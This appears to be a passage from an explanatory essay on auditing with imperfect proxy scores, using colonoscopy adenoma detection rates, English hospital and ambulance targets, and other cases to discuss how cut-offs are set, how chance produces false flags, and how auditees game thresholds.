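A bigger improvement usually comes from collecting better evidence on the few auditees that the weak proxy flags. Cronbach and Gleser studied such two-stage decisions too. Take 1,000 doctors, of whom 100 are in the true worst tenth, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 that flags 100. About 22 of those flagged are poor and 78 are not. Suppose expert reviewers correctly identify 90% of the poor doctors and wrongly condemn 10% of the others. They confirm about 20 poor doctors and 8 good ones, so the predictive value rises from 22% to 72%. That is still below the 80% needed for loss of licence in the example. If the reviewers condemned only 5% of the good doctors, it would reach 84%. Only the 100 flagged doctors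 need a review, and nobody loses a licence because of the proxy alone. Some AI laws similarly use the computing power that went into training a model as a first filter.

The first stage misses 78 of the 100 poor doctors, so they never reach the second. Flagging the worst 30% would send about 51 of the 100 to review, but it would require three times as many reviews. The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge each doctor independently of the score. If they know that a doctor was flagged for a bad score, they may look until they find something wrong, and the second stage will then partly repeat the first.

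In 2013 England ran a two-stage audit of whole hospitals. After a scandal over poor care at the Mid Staffordshire trust, the government asked Bruce Keogh, the health service's medical director, to examine trusts with persistently high death rates. He chose 14 of the country's 141 acute trusts, each an outlier for two years running on one of two death-rate measures, the HSMR or the SHMI (Keogh, 2013, *Review into the quality of care and treatment*). Teams of 15 to 20 people, including patients, senior doctors, student nurses and managers, then made announced and unannounced visits. Keogh thought the discussion groups with patients and staff were probably the most powerful part of the process. The teams found problems at all 14 trusts, including some that nobody had disclosed before. The government put 11 of the trusts into "special measures", a form of close supervision (*Jeremy Hunt sets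 out plans to tackle mediocrity and inadequate leadership*).

Finding problems at all 14 trusts flagged for high mortality is little evidence that death rates predict poor quality. Socialist Health Association's *Background to the Keogh review* (2013) points out that the review had no baseline because it looked at no other trusts, and that some trusts outside the 14 also had high mortality and problems with quality. If teams of that size would have found serious problems at nearly any hospital, choosing trusts at random would have worked as well. Keogh reports that the two mortality measures produced completely different lists of outliers, which is hard to explain if both were good guides to the same thing. The inspections may still have been well worth making, even if the flags were close to random, because they found problems that needed fixing.

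### Should a weak proxy carry any consequence?

Hogan and colleagues argue that neither mortality ratio should serve even as a "smoke alarm" for poor hospitals until someone has shown that it works as one, partly because a flag does harm before any inspector arrives. Spiegelhalter (2013), in *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?*, recounts that before Keogh's review came out, newspapers reported that 13,000 people had "died needlessly" at the 14 trusts. The review gave no such number, and Keogh called it "clinically meaningless and academically reckless" to derive counts of avoidable deaths from these ratios. In the terms of the rule, publicity had turned a closer look into a public condemnation, which raised $C$ many times over without changing the predictive value.

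Those who favour acting on imperfect measures answer that waiting also leads to deaths. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied one statistical method to two English scandals. The method adds up evidence with each new death and raises an alarm when the total crosses a set boundary. For infant heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where the data ran to 1995, it could have raised an alarm once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. For Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his elderly patients over two decades, it could have done so in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group. Digital Health's *Keogh issues death rates warning* reports that the HSMR alerted regulators to Mid Staffordshire in 2007.

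These cases show that a threshold can catch extreme failures, but not that it can sort ordinary hospitals by quality. Researchers picked Bristol and Shipman because they already knew what had happened. In both cases the deaths were themselves the harm, so the measure was much closer to the target than a hospital-wide death rate is to the quality of care. The two possible alarms for Shipman were twelve years apart, depending on choices that someone would have had to make in advance. The researchers also didn't test the method on thousands of innocent family doctors to see how many false alarms it would raise, although it raised none in a third set of data, on a team of London heart surgeons.

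The two sides disagree less than they seem to if the consequence is a private, inexpensive check. A proxy with no real link to the target sends inspectors to a random sample, which many audits do on purpose. Even this use has two risks. The correlation may be negative, which would steer inspectors away from the auditees that most need them, or those who pass may take the result as proof that all is well. Keogh found that some hospital boards used data simply for reassurance. An auditor can guard against both risks by sending the same inspectors to a few auditees that passed, without telling the inspectors who was flagged. For a severe consequence, the objectors are right, because the predictive value has to be high and an unvalidated proxy gives no grounds for thinking that it is.

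## Setting the cut-off and allowing for chance

Once an auditor has decided what a flag will lead to, someone must choose the score that triggers it. Outcome data can settle that choice only if patients' risk changes sharply at some score. If risk is high for patients whose doctors score below a certain point, and equally low for all other patients, the cut-off belongs at that point, because pushing doctors to score higher would not reduce risk further.

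The roughly straight line that Corley and colleagues found for the ADR has no such bend to suggest a cut-off. The 3% reduction in interval cancers per point compounds, so if raising ADR works as well as the association suggests, each further ten points would prevent slightly fewer cancers. Starting from the rate in their lowest fifth of doctors, going from 20% to 30% would prevent about 2.3 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, from 30% to 40% about 1.7, and from 40% to 50% about 1.3. A cut-off of 19% would have flagged a fifth of their doctors, and a cut-off of 35% would have flagged more than four-fifths. Choosing between the two is a policy decision about how much retraining is justified to prevent one cancer.

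The later Polish study of 789 doctors did find a bend, at 26%. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26% linked to lower CRC risk* (2025) reports that, among doctors who started below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Among doctors who started higher, the two rates were almost the same (23.4 and 22.5). These data support a minimum of 26%, but they don't rule out a benefit from a higher one. The gain below 26% was a relative reduction of 22%, and the same reduction above it would come to only about 5 cancers per 100,000 person-years, which is within the margin of error.

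For serrated lesions, it looks more plausible that risk levels off above some detection rate. Huang and colleagues found 3.9 later cancers per 10,000 person-years among patients of the quarter of doctors with the lowest detection rates, and between 2.4 and 2.6 in the other three quarters. They took this as support for the American benchmark of 6%, because the lowest quarter ended at a detection rate of 6.4%. The result does favour a floor near 6% over a much higher one, but the 6.4% comes from dividing the doctors into quarters, and four groups can't show whether risk levels off at 3%, 6% or 8%. The lowest quarter's patients also had older examinations and probably poorer health, which would exaggerate the drop, and the Dutch study of serrated polyps suggested a steady gradient.

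Choosing a cut-off takes judgment even when a formula is used. *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR in Predicting Post Colonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Anderson, 2025) reports that 35% was the best point on an ROC curve for New Hampshire doctors. An ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of bad outcomes it would catch and the share of good ones it would wrongly flag. The usual rule for choosing the best point gives those two shares equal weight, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. In the same data, which included 178 cancers, risk was 44% lower once ADR passed 23% and lowest when ADR was above 44%, so someone could defend a cut-off of 23%, 35% or 44%.

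### How the American minimum rose from 20% to 35%

| Year | Minimum | Men / women | Examinations counted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, largely adopted in 2006 | 20% | 25% / 15% | From 2006, first screening examinations | Just below the average in screening studies |
| 2015 | 25% | 30% / 20% | Screening, from age 50 | Risk kept falling above 20% |
| 2024 | 35% | 40% / 30% | Screening, surveillance and diagnostic, from age 45 | Risk kept falling at higher ADRs, and the average had neared 40% |

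The 2015 guideline *Quality indicators for colonoscopy* calls the rationale for the first figure "very limited" and says the figure reflected a bias towards blaming doctors with very low ADRs for most failures to prevent cancer. Rex adds that the specialists didn't want a line that nearly every doctor would fail. The guideline moved the minimum to 25% because of Corley's results, although those results don't single out 25%. It told doctors below the line to take steps to improve, but warned that the figure was not a standard of care.

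Rex reports in *Average U.S. Adenoma Detection Rate Hits 40%* that the average American doctor's ADR was 40% by 2021, so a 25% minimum caught only doctors far below their colleagues. Lee had meanwhile argued for a higher minimum, citing the replication of Corley's study, in which risk was lowest at ADRs of 35% to 39.9% (hazard ratio 0.41 compared with ADRs under 20%). The task force chose 35% in 2024 and said that doctors below it should "undertake remedial measures", according to MDedge's *Five Key Measures to Ensure a Quality Colonoscopy*. Schoenfeld (2024) cautions in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* that the task force members' subjective opinions may have influenced how they graded the evidence, and that no specialist in grading methods helped them.

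The rise from 25% to 35% probably overstates how much stricter the standard became, because the task force also changed which examinations count. Lee's *Time to Simplify ADR Calculation for Colonoscopy Quality Reporting* summarises data on 487 doctors whose median ADR was 29.7% on screening examinations and 36.3% on all examinations. On those figures, 35% by the new count is about 28% by the old one. But the 36.3% includes colonoscopies after a positive stool test, which often find adenomas and which the American rule excludes. Rex expected the remaining kinds to average out near the screening rate, because examinations for symptoms usually find fewer adenomas. The new count could therefore explain between almost none and two-thirds of the ten-point rise. Starting at age 45 makes the new standard slightly stricter, because younger people have fewer adenomas. HealthDay's *Screening Colonoscopy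 IDs Similar Rates of CRC for 45 to 49* (2025) reports that screening found them in 35.4% of people aged 45 to 49 and 40.8% of those aged 50 to 54.

### Different patients, different cut-offs

A cut-off that suits one group of patients can be useless for another. Medical Xpress' *Colonoscopies in FIT-positive persons require much higher ADR than primary colonoscopy* describes a study of 362 Dutch doctors whose patients had all had a positive stool test. The doctors' median ADR was 67%. For every 1,000 patients, the researchers expected about 2 interval cancers within five years if the doctor's ADR was 70%, almost 3.5 if it was 60%, and more than 4.5 if it was 55%. A doctor at 55% would pass the American minimum by 20 points, yet their patients would have more than twice the risk of interval cancer of patients whose doctor was at 70%.

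The American task force set a separate target of 50% for examinations after a positive screening test, which that doctor would also meet. Rex suggests adding 15 to 20 points to the ordinary minimum, but notes that the right figure depends on how much blood counts as a positive test. A programme that refers only people with a lot of blood in the stool will find more adenomas per examination, so its doctors need a higher cut-off.

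Smaller differences in patient mix can decide whether a doctor near the cut-off passes. A doctor who finds adenomas in exactly 40% of men and 30% of women meets both of the separate 2024 minimums. But if four-fifths of the patients are women, the doctor's overall ADR is 32%, which is below the combined minimum.

Surveillance examinations raise the same difficulty, because people who have had adenomas tend to grow more. The median surveillance ADR in Lee's summary is 48.6%, and Love and colleagues found 65.6% at the Chicago hospital, against 47.0% for screening. Two equally good doctors might each find adenomas in 30% of screening patients and 49% of surveillance patients. If surveillance makes up a fifth of one doctor's work and two-fifths of the other's, their overall ADRs are 33.8% and 37.6%, and only the second doctor passes. Love and colleagues want separate benchmarks for this reason.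 But splitting the examinations leaves fewer in each group. Anderson found that counting all examinations made the confidence intervals around doctors' ADRs 28% narrower, about what a doctor would gain by doing almost twice as many examinations.

An auditor can keep most of that gain by applying each doctor's screening and surveillance rates to the same fixed mix. With 70% screening and 30% surveillance, both doctors score 35.7%.

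### How often chance flags the wrong doctor

A doctor's true ADR is the rate they would reach over an unlimited number of similar patients. If it is $p$ and the audit covers $n$ examinations, the measured rate varies around it with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a doctor's true adenoma detection rate is 40%, the rate measured over 100 examinations has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The 35% minimum is only about one standard deviation below the true rate, so the doctor will score below it about 13% of the time. With 500 examinations, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the chance of a wrong flag falls to about 1%.

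| True ADR | Chance of scoring below 35% on 100 examinations | On 200 | On 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 33% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| 37% | 30% | 26% | 17% |
| 40% | 13% | 6% | 1% |

The risk of a wrong flag adds up over repeated annual audits. A doctor with a true ADR of 40% who does 100 examinations a year has an even chance of being flagged at least once in five years.

More examinations help much less for doctors near the line. To hold the chance of a wrong flag to 5% for a doctor whose true rate is a distance $d$ above the cut-off, the audit needs roughly

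$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.645}{d}\right)^2$$

That takes about 260 examinations for a doctor with a true ADR of 40%, but about 1,600 for one at 37%. Mistakes near the cut-off do less harm if the consequence is mild, since patients of a doctor at 37% are hardly safer than those of a doctor at 34%. If the consequence is loss of work, a wrong flag harms a doctor at 37% as much as it would harm one at 40%.

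Rare findings make the problem worse. A doctor whose true serrated lesion detection rate is 8%, a third above the 6% benchmark, will fall below the benchmark about 18% of the time when the rate is measured over 100 examinations and 4% of the time over 500.

### Minimum volumes, confidence limits, funnel plots and pooling

The simplest protection against chance is a minimum volume, below which the auditor doesn't judge the score. The 75 screening examinations that Corley and colleagues required are too few to judge one doctor, since a doctor with a true ADR of 40% would fall below 35% about one time in five. The Czech screening programme sets its minimum at 100 preventive colonoscopies a year per centre, and *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that 199 of 204 centres met it in 2025. A minimum volume leaves everyone below it unaudited, including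 doctors who may do too few examinations to keep up their skills.

Confidence limits let the auditor keep low-volume doctors in the audit. The auditor flags a doctor only if the whole 95% interval lies below the cut-off, which means finding adenomas in 25 or fewer of 100 patients, or in 154 or fewer of 500 (30.8%). A doctor with a true ADR of 40% then has almost no risk of a wrong flag. But at low volumes the audit misses most of the doctors it should catch. A doctor with a true ADR of 30% has only a 16% chance of being flagged on 100 examinations, compared with 84% under the plain rule. On 500 examinations, the chance rises to about 67%. An auditor who cares more about protecting patients than about avoiding wrong flags could instead pass only doctors whose whole interval lies above the cut-off, but few low-volume doctors would then pass.

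A funnel plot shows the same reasoning for all auditees at once. It plots each doctor's score against the number of examinations, with a horizontal line at the average or the standard and curved limits on either side that narrow as the number of examinations grows. Around an average of 40%, the 95% limits are about 30% and 50% at 100 examinations, and 36% and 44% at 500. Even if 1,000 doctors were identical, about 25 would fall below the lower 95% limit, so auditors often add 99.8% limits. Only about one of the 1,000 would fall below the lower 99.8% limit.

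A funnel centred on the average can identify doctors who differ from their colleagues, but not a whole programme that performs badly. Centring it on the minimum standard solves this problem. At high volumes, the limits also become so narrow that ordinary differences between patients push doctors outside them. Adjusting for these differences reduces the problem.

Pooling five years of data brings a doctor with 100 examinations a year up to 500, but it delays the warning. If a doctor's ADR falls from 40% to 25%, the five-year average is still 37% after one bad year and drops below the 35% cut-off only at the end of the second. A clinic could act on the pooled score but still check each year's figure for a sudden fall.

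### Fixed, relative and graded standards

With a fixed cut-off, doctors know the standard in advance and all of them can meet it. In the Czech programme, 188 of the 204 centres met the 25% minimum in 2025. But a fixed number goes out of date. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that hospitals in the American veterans' system already averaged above 50% before some of them adopted detection software. In the same publication's *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric*, Anderson said that better technology and technique will keep raising detection rates, so the benchmark may have to move to 45%. Raising it would keep pushing low scorers to improve, but if software produces much of the rise, a higher average is weak evidence that patients need a higher minimum.

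A fixed cut-off also rewards improvement mainly near the line. Over 100 examinations, a doctor who raises their true ADR from 35% to 36% gains about 8 percentage points in the chance of passing, while a doctor who goes from 25% to 26% gains about 1. Yet by Corley's slope, the second improvement prevents about a third more cancers. Measuring ADR more accurately makes this imbalance worse. Over 500 examinations, the first doctor gains about 18 points and the second practically nothing.

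A percentile cut-off, such as flagging the lowest tenth, never needs updating. If every hospital installs software that raises all scores by the same amount, the same doctors are still flagged, but if only some install it, more doctors at the other hospitals are flagged. Other audits also use relative standards, such as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, which compares groups' selection rates. But a percentile rule would flag a tenth of doctors every year even if all were equally good. Most of those flagged would be doctors with few examinations, because their scores vary most. Doctors near the cut-off can also escape a flag by outscoring a colleague, which gives them a reason not to share what they know about finding adenomas.

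Graded scores attach a slightly larger consequence to each step down, so one unlucky patient can't turn a pass into a failure. If the relation between the measure and patient outcomes has no bend, graded scores also fit it better than any single cut-off does. They reward a doctor at 25% for reaching 26%, but they also reward a doctor at 50% for reaching 55%, where there is little evidence that patients benefit. An auditor can avoid rewarding that by flattening the scale at the top, for instance at 45%. A graded score doesn't determine when a doctor must retrain or stop working, so a programme meant to enforce either also needs at least one cut-off.

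## How people and institutions game thresholds

Once auditees know the cut-off, some will look for the easiest way to meet it. Gaming means improving the proxy score without a matching improvement in what the proxy is meant to measure. It ranges from fraud to choices a manager might call sensible, such as seeing new patients first because only they count toward the score.

### How measurement moves effort

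*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but its workers may do lower-quality work or neglect the machines.

Suppose a doctor has ten spare hours a week to spend on more careful work. Of these, $t_1$ hours go to searching for adenomas, which raises the doctor's ADR, and $t_2$ hours go to removing growths completely, which no score records. Each extra hour on a task helps patients less than the one before:

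$$B = 4\sqrt{t_1} + 4\sqrt{t_2}$$

The doctor cares about patients but also gets a bonus worth $b$ for each hour of searching. The best split, for the doctor, makes one more hour worth the same on either task:

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{t_1}} + b = \frac{2}{\sqrt{t_2}}$$

| | No bonus ($b=0$) | Bonus ($b=4/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours searching (measured) | 5 | 9 |
| Hours on complete removal (unmeasured) | 5 | 1 |
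| Benefit to patients | 17.9 | 16.0 |

If the bonus only moves the doctor's effort around, measured effort rises by 80% and patients are about a tenth worse off. Patients would be better off if the bonus also led the doctor to search for a little over three extra hours.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker's pay is a fixed sum plus $\alpha_1$ for each unit of the first task and $\alpha_2$ for each unit of the second. If the worker finds both tasks equally tiring, they will do both only when $\alpha_1=\alpha_2$, because otherwise they can earn more by moving an hour to the better-paid task. An employer who cannot measure the second task has to set $\alpha_2$ to zero. To get both tasks done, the employer must also set $\alpha_1$ to zero and pay a fixed wage. This works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. In less extreme cases, the reward for one task should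 be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure.

An English hospital met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that is probably an undercount. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) takes the case from a parliamentary report.

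Because a fixed cut-off rewards improvement mainly near the line, this pull is strongest for doctors who are close to passing or failing.

### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

A proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four types of failure, starting from a regulator who accepts everything that scores above a threshold.

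| Type | What goes wrong | Example from colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects good luck | A doctor with an outstanding ADR over 50 examinations probably has a lower true ADR |
| Extremal | The link changes outside the range where people observed it | Raising ADR from 50% to 70% may prevent no further cancers |
| Causal | The auditor's own intervention breaks the link | Software raises ADR without making the doctor more careful |
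| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A doctor stops looking after finding one adenoma |

Only the adversarial type is gaming, but it often exploits the others. For example, an auditee can take advantage of luck by taking a test many times and reporting the best result. An AI developer can do this by trying several versions of a model on a public leaderboard.

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the metric and $G$ the goal, and call it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest type to correct, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Both are right. For ADR, shrinking a high score towards the group average gives a better estimate of the true rate, but it cannot raise the true rate to match the score.

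*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that selecting high scores does little damage if the errors follow a normal curve. But if very large errors are much more common than very large real differences, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. This is because some auditees just above a high cut-off got there on merit, while nearly all those far above it got there by error. In a clinic's records, for instance, the most extreme ADRs may well be typing mistakes.

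Extremal failures can come from a formula that was too simple or from a real change in the relation between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. For adversarial failures, they retell the story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. They call the story "supposed", and better-documented cases exist.

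### Why an auditor should rely less on a score people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decision-maker should give to such a score. In their model, the score is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is the score the auditee would have without gaming, which the auditor wants to know. The parameter $\gamma$ is the auditee's ability or willingness to game, $m$ is how easy the score is to manipulate, and $\beta$ is the weight the auditor gives the score. More weight produces more gaming. Differences in $\gamma$ cause the problem, because an auditor could subtract the gaming if everyone did the same amount.

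Suppose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m=1$. Once the auditor has corrected for the average amount of gaming, the expected squared error of the decision is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between auditees, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

An auditor who expects no gaming sets the weight on the proxy to $\beta=1$. Auditees then game the proxy, and in the new data, the best weight is 0.5. When the auditor switches to 0.5, gaming falls and the best weight rises to 0.8. If the auditor keeps adjusting, the weight settles at 0.68, but the auditor would do better by committing in advance to 0.59.

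| Weight on the score | How the auditor arrives at it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Expects no gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting to new data | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance | 0.29 |

Near 0.68, cutting the weight slightly wastes almost no information, while the drop in gaming makes the score more informative. Staying committed to the lower weight is hard because there is less gaming at 0.59, which makes 0.74 look like the best weight based on the data. An auditor who then raises the weight to 0.74 will bring the gaming back.

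The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is modest, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be much larger when the worst auditees are also the most inclined to game the measure. Their result applies to decisions that change steadily with the score, so the exact weights do not carry over to a pass-or-fail threshold. It also assumes that effort spent on raising the score is worthless. If students learn something useful while preparing for a test, giving the test more weight may be better.

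### Moving borderline cases over the line

From 2001, the English government gave every public health care organisation a yearly star rating based mainly on a few key targets, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. That standard had existed since 1996, but some ambulance services still reached only about 40% in time in 1999–2000. After it became a key target, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

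Some of that gain was not real. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually with each extra minute. In the corrected records, it jumped at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as under eight. Services also had discretion over which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Differences between patients cannot easily explain so wide a range, although an unclear definition could account for some of it.

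Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The rule covered 98% of patients from 2004 and later 95% (NBER summary, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*). The distribution of waiting times peaked at the four-hour mark. Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole gap.

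A peak in waits just before the four-hour limit does not prove gaming, because a doctor who hurries to treat a patient by three hours and fifty minutes produces the same peak as a clerk who alters the time. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses the peak to estimate the target's effects. Its method, called bunching, compares the actual distribution of waits with the smooth distribution expected without a limit. The paper estimates that the target cut 21 minutes from the affected patients' time in the department. Doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively, which could have been a way of stopping the clock, but mortality fell by 14%.

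Altering the recorded times could not have lowered mortality. If the estimate is sound, a good part of the improvement must therefore have been real, and the target led to better care as well as gaming. The estimate depends on how well the researchers reconstructed the waits that would have occurred without the target. Gruber and colleagues conclude from the severity of patients' conditions and the crowding of hospitals that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

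### Neglecting those far from the line

From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. A school gained nothing under this measure from improving a pupil who would pass anyway or one who had no realistic chance of passing. To test whether Chicago schools responded to this incentive, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when the law had just come in, with fifth-graders who took it in 2001 and had the same scores two years before their own test.

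Pupils in the middle scored roughly a tenth of a standard deviation higher under the new law. The weakest pupils did not improve, and evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The researchers found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own test-based penalties in 1996. They did not observe how teachers spent their time, and the new lessons may simply have suited average pupils best. But the pattern is what one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the cut-off. The extra learning in the middle was probably real, so the rising pass rate was misleading mainly because it hid the weakest pupils' lack of progress.

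Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some English ambulance services moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more patients within eight minutes. If so, people in rural areas would have waited longer while the services' scores improved.

Auditees who score well above a cut-off have little reason to keep scoring that high. Soviet factories had a further reason to hold back, because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise director fulfilled 105% of the plan but never 125%. The national ADR minimum has risen with the American average, but this ratchet effect should be weak there because one doctor hardly moves that average. It would be strong at a clinic that based each doctor's next target on their last score.

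### Altering records

High school students in New York State have to pass the Regents examinations to graduate, usually with a score of at least 65 out of 100. For many years, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, counted how many students received each score and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They found far fewer scores than expected just below the cut-offs and more than expected at or just above them. They estimate that teachers had raised about 40% of the scores close to a cut-off.

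From 2011 the authorities no longer required schools to mark near-misses a second time, and then they moved the marking to teachers at other schools. The excess of scores at the cut-offs disappeared, so the researchers could compare similar students before and after the change. Raising a student's score increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. False passes seem to have kept some weak students from dropping out and let some stronger ones move on without learning the basics.

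Score manipulation was common before New York City began to rate schools on their results. The researchers conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Removing rewards and penalties for teachers would therefore not have stopped the manipulation. The old rule on second marking also raised scores, because it corrected marks that were too harsh but not those that were too generous.

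English hospitals altered records as well. According to Bevan and Hood, government auditors reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some changes came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, but others appeared deliberate. The following year, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three. Across the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody checked the figures systematically, so the true share is unknown.

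### Performing only under test conditions

For many years the European Union rated cars' fuel use and carbon emissions with a laboratory test that followed a fixed sequence of speeds, which manufacturers knew in advance. Good ratings became much more valuable to manufacturers once the EU set emission limits for each manufacturer's new cars and many governments tied car taxes to the ratings. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with Dutch drivers' actual fuel use, based on data from a company whose payment cards record the litres bought and the distance driven.

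In the mid-2000s, cars used less than 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. By 2014, new models used over 40% more. Ordinary differences between road and laboratory conditions can explain a constant gap, but not one that more than doubles as the policy tightens. Some of the growth may be innocent, since technology such as switching the engine off at a standstill can save more fuel in the test than on a motorway, but Reynaert and Sallee attribute the increase mainly to gaming.

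Gaming the test was cheaper than building more efficient engines, and competition passed some of the savings on to buyers. In most of the study's simulations, buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost by choosing cars based on false information. Emissions, which the rule was meant to cut, fell less than the ratings suggested.

Doctors also behave differently when they know someone is checking. In a study that Rex describes, researchers filmed colonoscopies first without the doctors' knowledge and then with it. The doctors examined patients more thoroughly when they knew about the camera, so they evidently understood good technique but did not always use it. ADR is less exposed to this problem than a one-off inspection because it covers all of a doctor's eligible examinations over the year.

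### Stopping after the first adenoma

A second adenoma in the same patient does not raise a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR), so critics worry about "one and done", the practice of searching less carefully after finding the first. In studies, 37–47% of the examinations that found any adenomas found more than one. At those rates, if a doctor with an ADR of 35% always stopped at the first, about 13 to 16 of every 100 patients would go home with an adenoma that a full search would have found, and the ADR would not change.

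Fedewa, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of 'one and done' in adenoma detection rates*, looked for the practice among 69 doctors in New Hampshire who examined 25,324 screening patients between 2009 and 2014. They calculated each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and the average number of adenomas in examinations that found any. A doctor fitted the pattern if they met the 20% minimum ADR at the time but fell below the group's average of 1.5 adenomas in those examinations. Only five doctors did, and none of them had an ADR of 25% or more.

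The published share of about 7% is those five out of all 69 doctors, including those who failed the minimum. The spread of ADRs implies that between 35 and 52 doctors met it, so the share among them was roughly 10–14%. Even that may be too high, because a doctor with an average number of examinations and a true figure of 1.6 adenomas per positive examination would fall below 1.5 by chance about one time in five. All five doctors had ADRs between 20% and 25%, which fits either aiming for a bare pass or moderate skill, since doctors with lower ADRs also tended to find fewer adenomas per positive examination (correlation 0.65).

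The cut-off of 1.5 was the group's own average, so if most of the doctors had stopped early, the average would have fallen and few of them would have stood out. Fedewa and colleagues acknowledge that there is no validated measure of the practice. The registry sent doctors feedback but did not threaten their jobs, and gaming could be more common where the penalty is severe.

In the large literature on ADR, Rex knows of only one clear case of "one and done", where doctors search less after finding the first adenoma. The doctors in that case did not know that anyone was measuring their ADR. They were probably responding to a payment rule, since American insurers generally pay only for the first polyp a doctor removes. Dilly and Kahi, however, write that some doctors do search less after the first adenoma when an audit measures ADR. On present evidence, the practice exists but is uncommon among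 doctors who comfortably meet the standard.

### Relabelling the reason for the examination

When ADR covered only screening examinations, a doctor could raise it by classifying examinations after seeing the results. For a patient who was due for screening and also had mild symptoms, the doctor could record the examination as screening if it found an adenoma and as an investigation of symptoms if it did not.

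Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients who are clearly there for screening and 20 who could be labelled as screening or not, and finds adenomas in 30% of each group. Honest labelling gives an ADR of 30%. Labelling the 20 as screening only when they have an adenoma gives 66 positive examinations out of 206, or 32%. With 100 ambiguous patients instead of 20, the ADR would be 39%. How much relabelling raises the ADR therefore depends on the number of ambiguous patients, and the effect seems to be small in practice. Dilly and Kahi report that when Rex and colleagues calculated ADR with and without such relabelling, the results were similar.

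National data cannot show how often doctors relabel examinations. In the large American database that Aloysius and colleagues analysed, the typical doctor found polyps in 25.5% of screening examinations and 19.4% of those done for symptoms. Relabelling would produce a gap in that direction, but so would ordinary differences between the two groups of patients.

A cruder trick is to raise a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) by recording surveillance patients, who have had polyps before, as screening patients. *Adenoma and Polyp Detection Rates in Colonoscopy according to Indication* (Boroff, Disbrow and colleagues, 2017) reports an ADR of 50% for surveillance and 33% for screening in 3,436 examinations at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Arizona. At those rates, if one in ten of the patients a doctor recorded as screening were really there for surveillance, the doctor's screening ADR would rise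 from 33% to about 35%.

In 2024 the American rule changed to count screening, surveillance and diagnostic examinations together, which removes most of the incentive for both tricks. The rule still excludes examinations after a positive stool test, so the most effective trick now would be to record one of these as routine screening. That would be risky, because the test result is normally in the patient's records.

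### Removing harmless polyps

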